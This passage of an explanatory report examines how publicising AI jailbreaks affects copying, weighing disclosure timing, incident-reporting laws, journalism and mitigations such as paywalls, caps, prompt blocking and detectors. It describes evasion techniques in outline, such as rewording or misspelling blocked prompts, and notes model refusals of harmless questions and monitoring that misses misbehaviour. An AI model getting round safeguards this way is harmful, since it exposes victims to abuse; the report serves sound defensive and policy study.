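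The security company VulnCheck keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and added 495 in the first half of 2026. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 23.43% of these had evidence of exploitation on or before the day the flaw was published, down from 28.93% in 2025. But attackers were quicker to use flaws that were already public, with the median time from publication to known exploitation falling from 120 days to 80, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

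CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) gives much shorter times. CrowdSec collects attack reports from servers that run its free security software. Of 332 exploited flaws it tracked between late 2024 and mid-2026, attackers used 36% within a day of publication, another 27% within a week and a further 22% within 30 days. That makes 85% within about a month, compared with about 39% on VulnCheck's list. The figures probably differ mainly because VulnCheck's list includes many old flaws that attackers have only recently started using. About 30% of its 495 flaws had been public for more than a year.

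All these percentages exclude the great majority of flaws, which have no known attacks. The 495 newly exploited flaws are equal to 1.4% of the number published in the same six months, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). Jailbreaks on forums seem to follow the same pattern, since most attracted hardly any visible copying.

News reports sometimes confuse exploited flaws with all flaws that have public attack code. In November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike published research on flaws for which somebody had released working attack code. Cerrudo (2026), in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*, wrote that attackers had used 91% of the exploited flaws in this group within 48 hours. Lagonsin (2026), in *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*, applied the 91% to the whole group, including any flaws that had not been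 exploited.

Suppose 1,000 flaws have public code and attackers exploit 100 of them, 91 within two days. Cerrudo's percentage would be 91%, but the share of all 1,000 would be 9.1%. Cerrudo's version is more plausible because attackers exploit so few published flaws. On either reading, attackers can be very fast once they have working code, and in the fastest case they needed 35 minutes.

Publicity can also change who attacks. Mandiant saw at least two groups exploit flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patches came out in July 2025, and three more groups afterwards. *From exclusive to widespread*, an October 2026 conference talk by Zettl-Schabath and Roy, describes this as the general pattern, with a few attackers using a flaw while it is secret and a larger number of opportunists exploiting it once it is public.

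### Suicide reporting and the content of a story

The software studies provide little evidence about how the wording of a news story affects its readers, but research on suicide reporting does address this. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) is a meta-analysis published in the medical journal BMJ. It covers 31 studies, and its main results come from the 20 with a moderate risk of bias.

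In studies that typically tracked the figures for about four weeks, suicides were 13% higher than expected after the media reported a celebrity's death by suicide (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%). When reports named the method, deaths by that method were 30% higher (18% to 44%). For reporting on suicide in general, the estimated increase was 0.2% per additional article, and the interval was also consistent with no effect.

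The 13% increase covers all suicides and the 30% increase covers only deaths by the reported method, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of naming the method. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to compare the same outcome after reports that named the method and similar reports that did not. Still, the larger increase in deaths by the reported method is what we would expect if that detail influenced some readers. Because total suicides also rose, it is unlikely that people who would have died anyway had merely changed method.

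The individual studies varied widely, and Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found signs of publication bias, so studies that found no effect may be missing from the literature. People also hear of a celebrity's death from friends and social media, so the research can't fully separate the effect of news reports from the effect of the death itself.

The useful finding for AI failures is that a report's content can matter, as well as its existence. The percentages don't carry over, because a person in a suicidal crisis has almost nothing in common with someone who wants a funny screenshot from a car dealer's chatbot. There is no reason to expect 13% or 30% more jailbreak attempts after a news story, and the 0.2% for general reporting doesn't show that a vague story about a chatbot is harmless.

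### How far the software results apply to AI models

After a software company releases a patch, each owner has to install it, and many wait weeks or months. In Arora and colleagues' model, θ therefore rises slowly, and attackers still have plenty of targets. A company that hosts its own AI model can change it for everybody at once, so θ for one exact prompt can go from zero to nearly one in an afternoon. If this were the only difference, surges of attacks on hosted models should end much sooner than attacks on software.

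But a fix for a model is often partial. The developer may block the published prompt and leave other wordings that still work, as users of the DAN jailbreak kept discovering. A good software patch, by contrast, closes a particular flaw however many times somebody attacks it.

If a fix stops 80% of the variants that people try, a single try succeeds 20% of the time. By the same formula as for crowd search, the chance of at least one success rises to about 49% after three independent tries and 89% after ten. If 80% of computer owners instead install a complete patch, even ten attacks on a patched machine will fail. A partial fix for everybody therefore mostly stops casual copycats, while a complete fix for most people also protects those people from persistent attackers.

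Patches for hosted models probably also reveal less to attackers. The spike in attacks that Arora and colleagues found after quiet patches makes sense because attackers could take a patch apart and discover a flaw they hadn't known about. Users of a hosted model can't inspect the change. They can only notice that the model refuses something it used to answer, and only if they know what to ask. Quietly fixing an unpublished jailbreak is therefore less likely to set off a surge in attacks than quietly patching software was in 2003.

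Copying a jailbreak takes less skill than exploiting a software flaw, so it should happen faster. Someone who reads a description of a software flaw usually still has to write or find attack code, which helps explain why the first attacks in Arora and colleagues' data took weeks. Lagonsin reports CrowdStrike's argument that published research reduces both the cost and the technical difficulty of this step. The text of a jailbreak can be used as it is, so C₀ is close to zero for anyone who sees it. Jailbreaks are therefore more like flaws whose attack code is public, where attacks can follow within minutes. Users of X could copy a request to Grok at least as quickly.

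Attackers' motives also differ. The software model assumes that attackers stop when attacks are no longer profitable. Someone who breaks a chatbot to amuse friends may get bored and stop while the method still works. Others may carry on after a fix because they enjoy beating it. Either possibility makes it risky to assume that attempts would come earlier while their total stayed the same, as happened in Mitra and Ransbotham's data.

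Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't recall their copies or change how they behave. A corrected version protects only those who switch to it, and anyone who wants to use a published jailbreak can keep the old one. The attacks Mitra and Ransbotham studied ended sooner after full disclosure, probably because defenders acted, but nobody can defend a copy the attacker controls. Attempts on downloaded copies also don't appear in the developer's logs, so a surge in them could go unmeasured.

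Publicity may nevertheless matter less for these users, because people with the skill to retrain a downloaded model can remove many of its refusals without a jailbreak. It probably matters more for companies that build products on such models. If somebody publishes a prompt injection that works on a popular downloadable model, each company has to update its own product, and some will be slow, leaving their customers at risk. This is the AI case most like an ordinary software flaw, so the software studies are most likely to apply to it.

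## When to disclose a failure and how much to say

Someone who finds a way to make an AI model fail can tell the developer, other developers, a regulator or the public. Whether to tell each one is a separate decision, and each needs different details at a different time. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer first and publishes after an agreed delay. This is common for software flaws, but it leaves open who else should hear about an AI failure during the delay and how much the finder should eventually publish.

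The finder should normally tell the developer first and share everything, including the exact prompt. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and drew on consultations with 49 experts, some of them at AI companies. Developers said they also need to know the model version and which product the finder used, because one model may be available on a website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' software.

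Other developers need a test they can run on their own models. Telling them early protects their users sooner, but each additional recipient could leak the information. Regulators mostly need to know what harm occurred and what the company is doing about it. Telling a government can have bigger consequences than publication, as the export controls on Claude Fable 5 showed.

Nearly all potential copycats are members of the public, so a public report can reach them. But the report can come in stages, starting with a warning that the weakness exists and explaining how it works later or not at all.

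### An invented example

While the person who found a failure waits to disclose it, others who already know how to exploit it keep doing so. Disclosure brings in new attackers, but it may also speed up the fix and warn users.

Suppose people who know a jailbreak make 100 attempts a day with it, and half succeed. The developer would need 30 days to fix the fault after a private report, but only 5 if the method were in the news. No matter when the finder publishes the method, newcomers add 1,000 attempts a day for the next 10 days, and half of those also succeed until the fault is fixed.

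If the finder publishes today, 1,100 attempts a day for 5 days produce 2,750 harmful outputs. If the finder waits, 100 attempts a day for 30 days produce 1,500. The newcomers then arrive after a complete fix is in place, so they add no harmful outputs. The table shows how the 100-day totals change when one assumption changes at a time.

| Invented case | Publish the method today | Publish it after the fix | Never publish it |
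|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 2,750 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| A private report takes 90 days to produce a fix | 2,750 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| People who already know make 500 attempts a day | 3,750 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| 20% of attempts still succeed after the fix | 5,650 | 4,900 | 2,900 |
| The fix has no effect | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

Publishing today is better if the developer is slow or the method is already popular. For a complete fix, the condition is

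k × D > (k + n) × P

where k is the number of daily attempts by people who already know, n is the number that publication adds, D is the number of days to a fix after a private report, and P is the number of days after publication. The success rate cancels out because it is the same on both sides. With the other numbers as described, publishing today is better if a private fix would take more than 55 days, or if people who already know make more than 200 attempts a day. If publicity doesn't speed up the repair at all, P equals D and publishing early can only increase the total.

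The less a fix achieves, the less the finder gains by waiting for it before publishing, because new attackers will succeed whenever they arrive. If the fix has no effect, the publication date doesn't change the total number of successful attacks, and only leaving the method out of the report reduces it.

The finder could also publish a warning today without the method. Suppose this gets the same 5-day fix and still attracts 1,000 attempts a day, but readers have to guess how the jailbreak works and only 5% of their attempts succeed. The total is then 500 harmful outputs, fewer than under any other option. This is a strong argument for separating the news of a failure from the instructions, but only if the method is hard to guess. Withholding the method would have made no difference with Grok, because users could get the harmful outputs just by asking for them.

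In practice, the finder knows few of these numbers. The number of people already using a method is especially hard to estimate from outside, since prompts can circulate on Discord for months before they appear publicly. The developer can estimate it much better, because it can search its logs for the method once it has the prompt, and it could share the result with the finder before they agree on a date. The example also counts all harmful outputs equally. If the output is working instructions for a weapon, one success may matter more than thousands of silly outputs, and a finder would need a much stronger reason to publish the method.

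### Reasons to publish early

Publicity puts pressure on developers. Sydney had apparently been hostile to users for three months before The New York Times published Roose's conversation with it, and Microsoft limited the chatbot the next day. The company may have been preparing the limits already, but the article probably influenced the timing.

People who favour delay can answer that a deadline also creates pressure, because a developer that knows a jailbreak will become public in seven weeks has a reason to fix it by then. They can also point to Grok, which was still undressing women seven months after 404 Media's article about it. Publication may therefore give attackers the method without causing enough outrage to force a fix, and the finder can't control the amount of outrage.

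Early publication also warns users, which helps most when they can do something about the danger. Someone whose AI agent might obey hidden text on a web page can stop giving it access to their email, and a company that has built a product on a vulnerable model can switch off the affected feature. But an ordinary ChatGPT user can do little about a jailbreak that other people use. Even when a warning is useful, users only need to know which feature to avoid, not what the hidden text says.

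The best argument for publishing the method itself is that outsiders can then check the developer's fix. A developer can block one prompt and announce a fix while other wordings still work, and outsiders who don't have the prompt can't find out. The finder could give it to a few independent testers instead, but they would try far fewer variations than a crowd and might depend on the developer for access. This is a reason to publish the method eventually, or at least to give it to testers the developer didn't choose, but not a reason to publish it before there is a fix to test.

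### Reasons to wait

The main reason to wait is that people can copy a jailbreak faster than a developer can repair the model. People began copying the attack on the car dealer's chatbot within hours. Supporters of early publication reply that the most dangerous attackers may already have the method. This is sometimes true, but to justify publishing early, the finder would need some evidence that many people were already using it. In the example, the few people already using the method don't justify attracting ten times as many attempts.

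Waiting is more complicated when several companies' models share the flaw. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, described such a case in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). Two researchers had each reported a jailbreak that worked on several chatbots with almost identical wording. One jailbreak affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the other affected seven of them.

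CERT/CC notified five of the companies on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, and published the notice on April 25. That gave the five companies 50 days to respond, Meta 38 and X 17. The notice describes each method in a few general sentences and gives no prompt. CERT/CC wrote that various companies had sent statements and changed their services, but the notice contains only one statement, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Readers could not tell from the notice which of the eight services were still vulnerable when the methods became public.

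An earlier notice, CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), concerned a single model, so there was only one company to wait for. With eight, a finder who waits for the slowest may wait indefinitely, and the method may come out anyway. Suppose each of the eight developers has a 90% chance of finishing a fix within 50 days, independently of the others. The chance that all eight finish is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If each also has a 5% chance of leaking the method in that time, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

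A fixed date is therefore better than a promise to wait for everyone, though it will leave some models exposed. SecurityWeek reported that the security company Kela got an old, well-known jailbreak, in which the model plays a grandmother, to work on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL, even though developers had had plenty of time to learn about it. No date would be late enough for models that people have already downloaded, so the finder should assume that some copies will never change and decide how much of the method to publish accordingly.

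### How developers receive reports

Many jailbreaks are posted on social media without going through a disclosure process. Longpre and colleagues attribute this partly to confusing reporting channels. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had a way to report flaws, and developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of problem.

Of the 12 systems in the survey, nine allow public disclosure, eight have some arrangement to coordinate with other organisations, and three let people report anonymously. Anthropic's programme on the bug-reporting site HackerOne, Google's programme for AI flaws and OpenAI's programme on Bugcrowd all allow public disclosure. OpenAI's separate form for reporting harmful content does not list public disclosure as an option.

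It is often unclear whether a jailbreak belongs in these programmes. Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack in its programme for security flaws and sends reports of prohibited content elsewhere. DeepSeek made a similar distinction in its reply to CERT/CC, calling the reported problem a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not a flaw in the system's architecture. A finder may therefore follow the rules for security flaws and then learn that the company doesn't consider the jailbreak a security flaw.

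Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both, although the three developers' programmes have arrangements for coordination. Most finders must therefore report a shared flaw separately to every company. Only CERT/CC and Google ask on their forms whether the flaw is already public or soon will be. Organisations that receive reports told the researchers that they need this information to decide what to fix first. Reports usually contain no better indication of how many people know about the flaw.

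Some proposals would make sharing easier. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends disclosure centres to which developers and government agencies could subscribe. Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged with one of its Llama models. FLARE-AI is a reporting tool that prepares one report and, if the finder wishes, sends it to several developers, agencies and databases. It accepts reports of any kind of flaw, including flaws that have not yet caused harm, as Longpre and others proposed in 2025.

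Such a system could shorten the delay for shared flaws, but a central store of unrepaired jailbreaks would attract attackers. FLARE-AI avoids keeping one by leaving the finder in control of each report. The finder still has to choose recipients carefully, because every copy sent could leak.

### What researchers leave out

Researchers can publish their findings without publishing all the material behind them. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a paper on weaknesses in language models, makes public its test procedure, scoring rules, summary results and prompts with the sensitive parts removed. Only peer reviewers and the affected companies can see the complete transcripts and the key showing which company's model produced which result.

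Readers can judge the argument and the scale of the problem from the public set, but a copycat would have to reconstruct the missing parts of the prompts and guess where to try them. The drawback is that readers can't repeat the experiment exactly or tell whether the model they use did badly.

0DIN, Mozilla's programme for buying reports of AI flaws, sells part of what it withholds from the public. Its public page on *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Apocalyptic Scenario" Tactic* gives a short summary and test scores for several models, while customers get the full prompts, variants and early access. This pays for research and lets companies protect their products before the public hears of a jailbreak. But only paying customers get the prompt, and they may not include every company with an affected product.

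### What the reporting laws require

AI incident laws in the European Union, California and New York deal mainly with reports to the authorities. They apply when serious harm has happened, or in a few cases when it looks likely, so a published jailbreak does not by itself create a duty to report.

One of the EU AI Act's two sets of reporting rules applies to the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". Their developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. Developers can show that they comply with the law by voluntarily following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which sets the deadlines. It allows 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other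 serious harm or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The other set is in Article 73 and applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in some hiring decisions. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* gives deadlines of 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm. Under another rule it describes, a company investigating an incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A company rushing out a fix during a surge would be wise to notify them first and keep a copy of the old version.

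Article 73 has little practical effect so far. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* does not list Article 73 among the postponed parts of the Act, but it does list the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The guidance on Article 73 that the European Commission (2025) issued for consultation also seems to still be a draft.

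California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover "critical safety incidents" with the largest models and define them in the same way. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model and somebody dies or is injured
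- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. None of the failures described so far, from Tay to Grok, clearly qualifies.

| Duty | Deadline | Can the public see the reports? | Status in December 2026 |
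|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days under the Code | No, the authorities must keep them confidential | In force since August 2025 |
| EU, high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days | No, the authorities must keep them confidential | Main rules postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No, but an anonymised summary is due yearly from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
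| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No, but an anonymised summary is due yearly from 2028 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

The New York details come from the State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act in early 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the bill also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

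None of these laws seems to address copying. The California and New York definitions fit it badly because they count the harm from a single incident. If 60 people copied one jailbreak and each used it to injure one person, the total would exceed the threshold of 50, but a court might well see 60 incidents that each fell below it.

The EU Code comes somewhat closer. It tells developers to look for incidents in media reports, social media posts and research papers, so a published failure should at least prompt a company to check. A full report must include the inputs that led to the incident, any bypassed safeguards and any related pattern in the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses. Developers may combine several similar incidents in one report. That could give the AI Office a useful picture of a surge, although the Code doesn't ask developers to say whether later attackers copied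 earlier ones.

A separate part of the AI Act may matter more for cases like Grok, though it regulates products and doesn't cover when to disclose a failure. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Orrick, the ban also covers systems designed for other purposes if such outputs are "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. After thousands of people have copied a failure in public, a company could hardly call it unforeseeable.

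Keeping these reports confidential hides attack methods from copycats, but it also hides the reports from anyone who wants to study whether publicity increases attacks. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* makes a related complaint that the public may never see what companies report to California's emergency services office. The yearly summaries will be anonymous totals, and the definitions are so narrow that those totals may cover few incidents.

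### What journalists can leave out

A journalist can usually explain a failure without enabling readers to repeat it. Readers need to know which system failed, what it produced, how hard that was to get, and what the developer did about it. They rarely need the exact prompt. Readers of Stokel-Walker's article about Claude's election plan, for example, could judge how serious the failure was, but a copycat got only a rough idea of where to start.

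By contrast, The Washington Post printed the opening lines of DAN, and some articles about Grok quoted typical requests word for word. The articles would have lost little without these details. Screenshots need the same care because they often show the question along with the shocking answer. Journalists can also leave out rewordings that users have found since the last fix and links to the forums where a prompt is circulating. Research on suicide reporting gives some reason to think that details of method affect what readers do, although nobody seems to have tested this with jailbreaks.

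A general description can still help attackers. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, repeated CERT/CC's outline of the two jailbreaks that worked on several chatbots. The article included no prompt to copy, but readers learned what kind of scenario to try. A newspaper for the general public could have said only that the same trick worked on eight chatbots.

Deciding whether to report that a failure can still be triggered is harder. Attackers learn that the method is worth trying, but this is also the fact most likely to embarrass the company into acting, and users who could protect themselves need to know it. Journalists should normally include it. They can reduce the risk by giving the developer the prompt a few days before publication, unless the method is already so widespread that waiting would not protect anyone.

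Sometimes there is nothing useful to leave out. A story about Google's AI Overviews misreading the word "disregard" has to mention the word, and it does no harm if a few more people search for it. With Grok, a reporter explaining how easy the abuse was had to reveal that users only needed to ask. Omitting the wording of the requests would have spared some victims a few imitators at most. Omitting the victims' account names may have been more useful, since two women said that the requests aimed at them increased after they complained in public.

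When a journalist leaves out the prompt, readers have to trust that the failure was real. The fake screenshots of Google's AI Overviews gave them reason to be suspicious. The journalist can report how many times the test worked, keep the full transcript and have an outside expert repeat the test. The journalist can also name the expert and quote the developer's response, which gives readers more evidence than a screenshot would.

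### When missing evidence misleads

Withholding details can also make a system look safer than it is. In August 2026, Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the danger of catastrophic harm from its models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part on models that might act against their developers' intentions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based on the internal version.

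They thought the risk was probably low, as Anthropic had claimed. But examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold those examples, since showing what monitoring misses could help somebody evade it. Even so, people who had only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much.

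Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it made no redactions and that they did not change their conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from the following month, had terms that were more helpful to readers. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could say whether it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. Similarly, if developers redact the safety documents that California and New York laws require them to publish, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the originals for five years.

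Someone publishing a jailbreak could do the same by saying that the prompts are missing, how far the conclusions depend on them and who has checked them. *Unvalidated Trust* also offers reviewers and affected companies a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the restricted files. If the files are later released, anyone with the code can confirm that they haven't been changed.

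## Limiting the damage during a surge

A developer can rarely fix a failure fully before many people start trying to exploit it. In the meantime, the developer can use quicker measures, but most of these also affect people who have done nothing wrong.

Each measure affects at least one factor in the product total requests × adversarial share × success rate. The times in the table are rough estimates for a company that hosts its own model.

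| Measure | Time needed | What it reduces | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the feature | Minutes to hours | Total requests, to zero | Everyone loses it |
| Restrict who may use it | Hours | Total requests, perhaps also the adversarial share | Excluded users lose it |
| Cap requests per user | Hours | Total requests, and the adversarial share if attackers are the heaviest users | Heavy users run out |
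| Cap conversation length | Hours | Success rate of failures that need long conversations | Long tasks get cut off |
| Block known prompts | Hours | Success rate of exact copies | Very little |
| Update a detector | A day to several weeks | Success rate of copies and variations | Some harmless requests refused |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Success rate | Other behaviour may change too |

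### Withdrawing the feature

Switching a feature off stops every attack on it, including unreported ones. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government's order to withhold Claude Fable 5 from foreign nationals arrived at 5:21 pm on June 12. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone the same day. It objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

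How much a withdrawal achieves depends on whether attackers can go elsewhere. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the one piece of attack code that Fable 5 had written for the Amazon researchers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, customers went without the model for almost three weeks while attackers lost hardly anything for this particular task. Tay, by contrast, had no substitute, because people wanted to see Microsoft's own chatbot say racist things in public.

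A developer can also withdraw a model from a single subject. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, as a precaution and not in response to a surge. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the system passed these questions to Claude Opus 5, which knows less about dangerous biology. People asking about their lab results got the weaker model, but Fable 5 still answered questions on other subjects. During a surge, a developer could make a similar switch for the affected subject while it works on a more precise safeguard.

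### Restricting who may use it

On January 8, 2026, when Grok's image output was about 14 times its earlier level, X limited image creation to paying users. As eWeek explained in *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery*, this shrinks the pool of users and leaves only people whom X can identify from their payment details. Having fewer users reduces total requests, and the adversarial share may also fall if people who fear identification stop asking for abusive images.

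A paywall also shuts out ordinary users who don't pay. Suppose a tenth of the invented chatbot's 14,000 attempts and 99,000 ordinary requests a day come from paying users. A paywall then cuts attempts to 1,400 a day. If 5% still succeed, harmful outputs fall from 700 a day to 70. But the company blocks 89,100 ordinary requests a day along with 12,600 attempts, or about seven requests for every attempt blocked.

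Conger and colleagues reported that X's restriction significantly reduced the number of images Grok posted. Abuse probably fell by less than the public count did, because the restriction applied only when people tagged Grok in a post, as Gold reported for CNN. Any user could still press an "edit image" button on X, and Grok's separate app and website still made images for free. Pictures made in the app did not appear on Grok's public account, so a count of its posts would not have included them. Some users may also have been losing interest by then.

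Even so, pushing people into the app may have slowed the copying, because others can't imitate a picture made in private unless somebody shares it.

The paywall did not lower the success rate, since anyone who paid could still make the images. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, quoted critics who called it "insulting" and "not effective". X addressed the success rate six days later, on January 14, by announcing that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid (LexisNexis, *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash*, 2026). According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X also said Grok would stop generating such images of real people in places where they are illegal.

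After that, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The ban also didn't cover the app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Nine reporters tried a series of prompts for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on February 3. Grok still produced sexualised images, even when they told it the person had not consented. However, Grok's public account was posting fewer of them, according to the Irish Examiner's version of the story, *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

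The ban suited the problem much better than the paywall did. Few people have a good reason to edit a photo to put a stranger in a bikini, but many people who didn't pay must have used Grok for harmless pictures. The paywall was presumably quicker to introduce, which would justify using it first, but X kept it after announcing the ban.

### Capping requests per user

A cap on requests per user works against a few persistent people but can fail completely against a crowd. If 500 people would make 20 attempts each, a cap of 5 reduces the total from 10,000 to 2,500. If 10,000 people make 3 attempts each, the same cap stops none of the 30,000 attempts.

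A stricter cap doesn't solve the problem. To cut the second crowd's attempts by three quarters, as in the first case, the company would have to allow each person less than one attempt. A cap of one would still leave 10,000 attempts, and it would limit everyone else to one request too, because the company can't reliably tell attempts from ordinary requests. Under a cap of five, the 500 persistent people could get back to 20 attempts each by opening four accounts.

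The WildChat logs include both people who used a prompt many times and people who used one only a few times. In the logs, 211 people used the Narotica prompt 3,903 times. A total limit of five uses per person would have cut this to at most 1,055. A daily limit would have prevented fewer of these uses, because they were spread over as much as 13 months. Many DAN users would never have reached the five-use limit.

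Grok seems to have had this kind of cap throughout its surge. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that X originally offered the image features free with daily limits. Grok still posted millions of images. In Bouchaud's incomplete sample, users averaged 2.4 images over about a week, so a daily limit would probably have affected few of them.

Caps are more useful against one determined person. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, somebody who makes 20 attempts has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A cap of 5 lowers that to 67%. A company could also cap only the requests its detector flags and suspend people who reach the limit. That would spare most heavy users but would work only as well as the detector.

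### Capping the length of conversations

Limiting the length of conversations prevents failures that take many messages to produce, without limiting how many times people can try. On February 17, 2023, Microsoft capped Bing at 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is a question and its reply (*The new Bing & Edge*). Users could still have ten full conversations a day, but could no longer have a two-hour conversation like Roose's.

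Microsoft said long conversations confused the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*, the company had seen this in conversations of 15 or more questions. The new limit was five questions, which left a wide margin for failures that started earlier.

To show that few people would lose much, Microsoft said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If both sides' messages count, these conversations had at least 25 turns, five times the new limit. The figure therefore doesn't show how many conversations lasted 6 to 24 turns, which the limit would also have cut short. Microsoft said that "the vast majority" of users found their answers within five turns, but it gave no number.

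The filter that blocked questions about the chatbot's feelings also blocked harmless questions a newcomer might ask. Tom's Hardware found that the chatbot ended conversations when asked "How are you?" or "What is Bing Chat?"

The following Tuesday, Microsoft raised the caps to 6 turns per conversation and 60 per day. Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* reported that Microsoft planned to allow 100 a day soon and to stop counting ordinary searches towards the total. Raising a limit in small steps is sensible because the company can stop if the failures return.

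A cap on conversation length does not stop jailbreaks that work on the first message, as many copied prompts do. It would have been almost useless against Grok's image edits, which took one request. It is better suited to cases like the election plan that Transformer got from Claude through a long exchange, though a patient attacker might still get around the cap by summarising one conversation at the start of the next.

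### Blocking the published wording

Once a prompt is public, the developer can block that exact text within hours and inconvenience almost nobody. If 80% of the 14,000 attempts in the invented case are exact copies, the block stops 11,200. The other 2,800 use different wording, and a very small change may be enough to get past the block.

Shen and colleagues tested their collection of jailbreak prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5. The main groups of prompts succeeded 67.1% of the time on average against the June 2023 version, but only 10.3% against the November version. The November version refused even harmless questions, such as the sum of 1 and 1, when they were attached to a jailbreak prompt. OpenAI had apparently added a safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves.

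They then put typing errors into the prompts and tried again.

| Share of words changed | Average success rate | Success rate of the most effective prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.103 | 0.477 |
| 1% | 0.269 | 0.517 |
| 5% | 0.388 | 0.778 |
| 10% | 0.279 | 0.857 |

Changing 10% of the words raised the success rate of the most effective prompts from 0.477 to 0.857. The average prompt gained less and never returned to its June level. It also did worse with 10% of its words changed than with 5%, perhaps because so many errors spoiled some prompts. On average, attackers needed fewer than ten rewritten versions to beat the original. They could also use ChatGPT to do the rewriting, which it refused less than 1% of the time.

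The safeguard sometimes failed to stop unpopular prompts. Three prompts from smaller groups, two of them from Discord, still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the November version. This fits the belief of the Discord users who wanted to protect prompts by keeping them off public platforms, but three prompts are too few to show that obscurity helped.

The same thing still happens with newer models. In June 2026 the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British AI security company, had got ChatGPT to produce violent and sexualised images by slightly altering a well-known prompt template. OpenAI said it had added safeguards against such requests. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), the researchers then found other ways round them. Mindgard's business is finding such weaknesses, so it tries harder than most readers of a news story would.

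### Updating a detector from a few examples

To stop the variations too, a developer can train its detector to recognise the method behind a published prompt. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how few examples this takes. They gave each defence one or a few successful examples of each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each kind, aimed at different harmful requests, and the defences learned from these and from harmless conversations.

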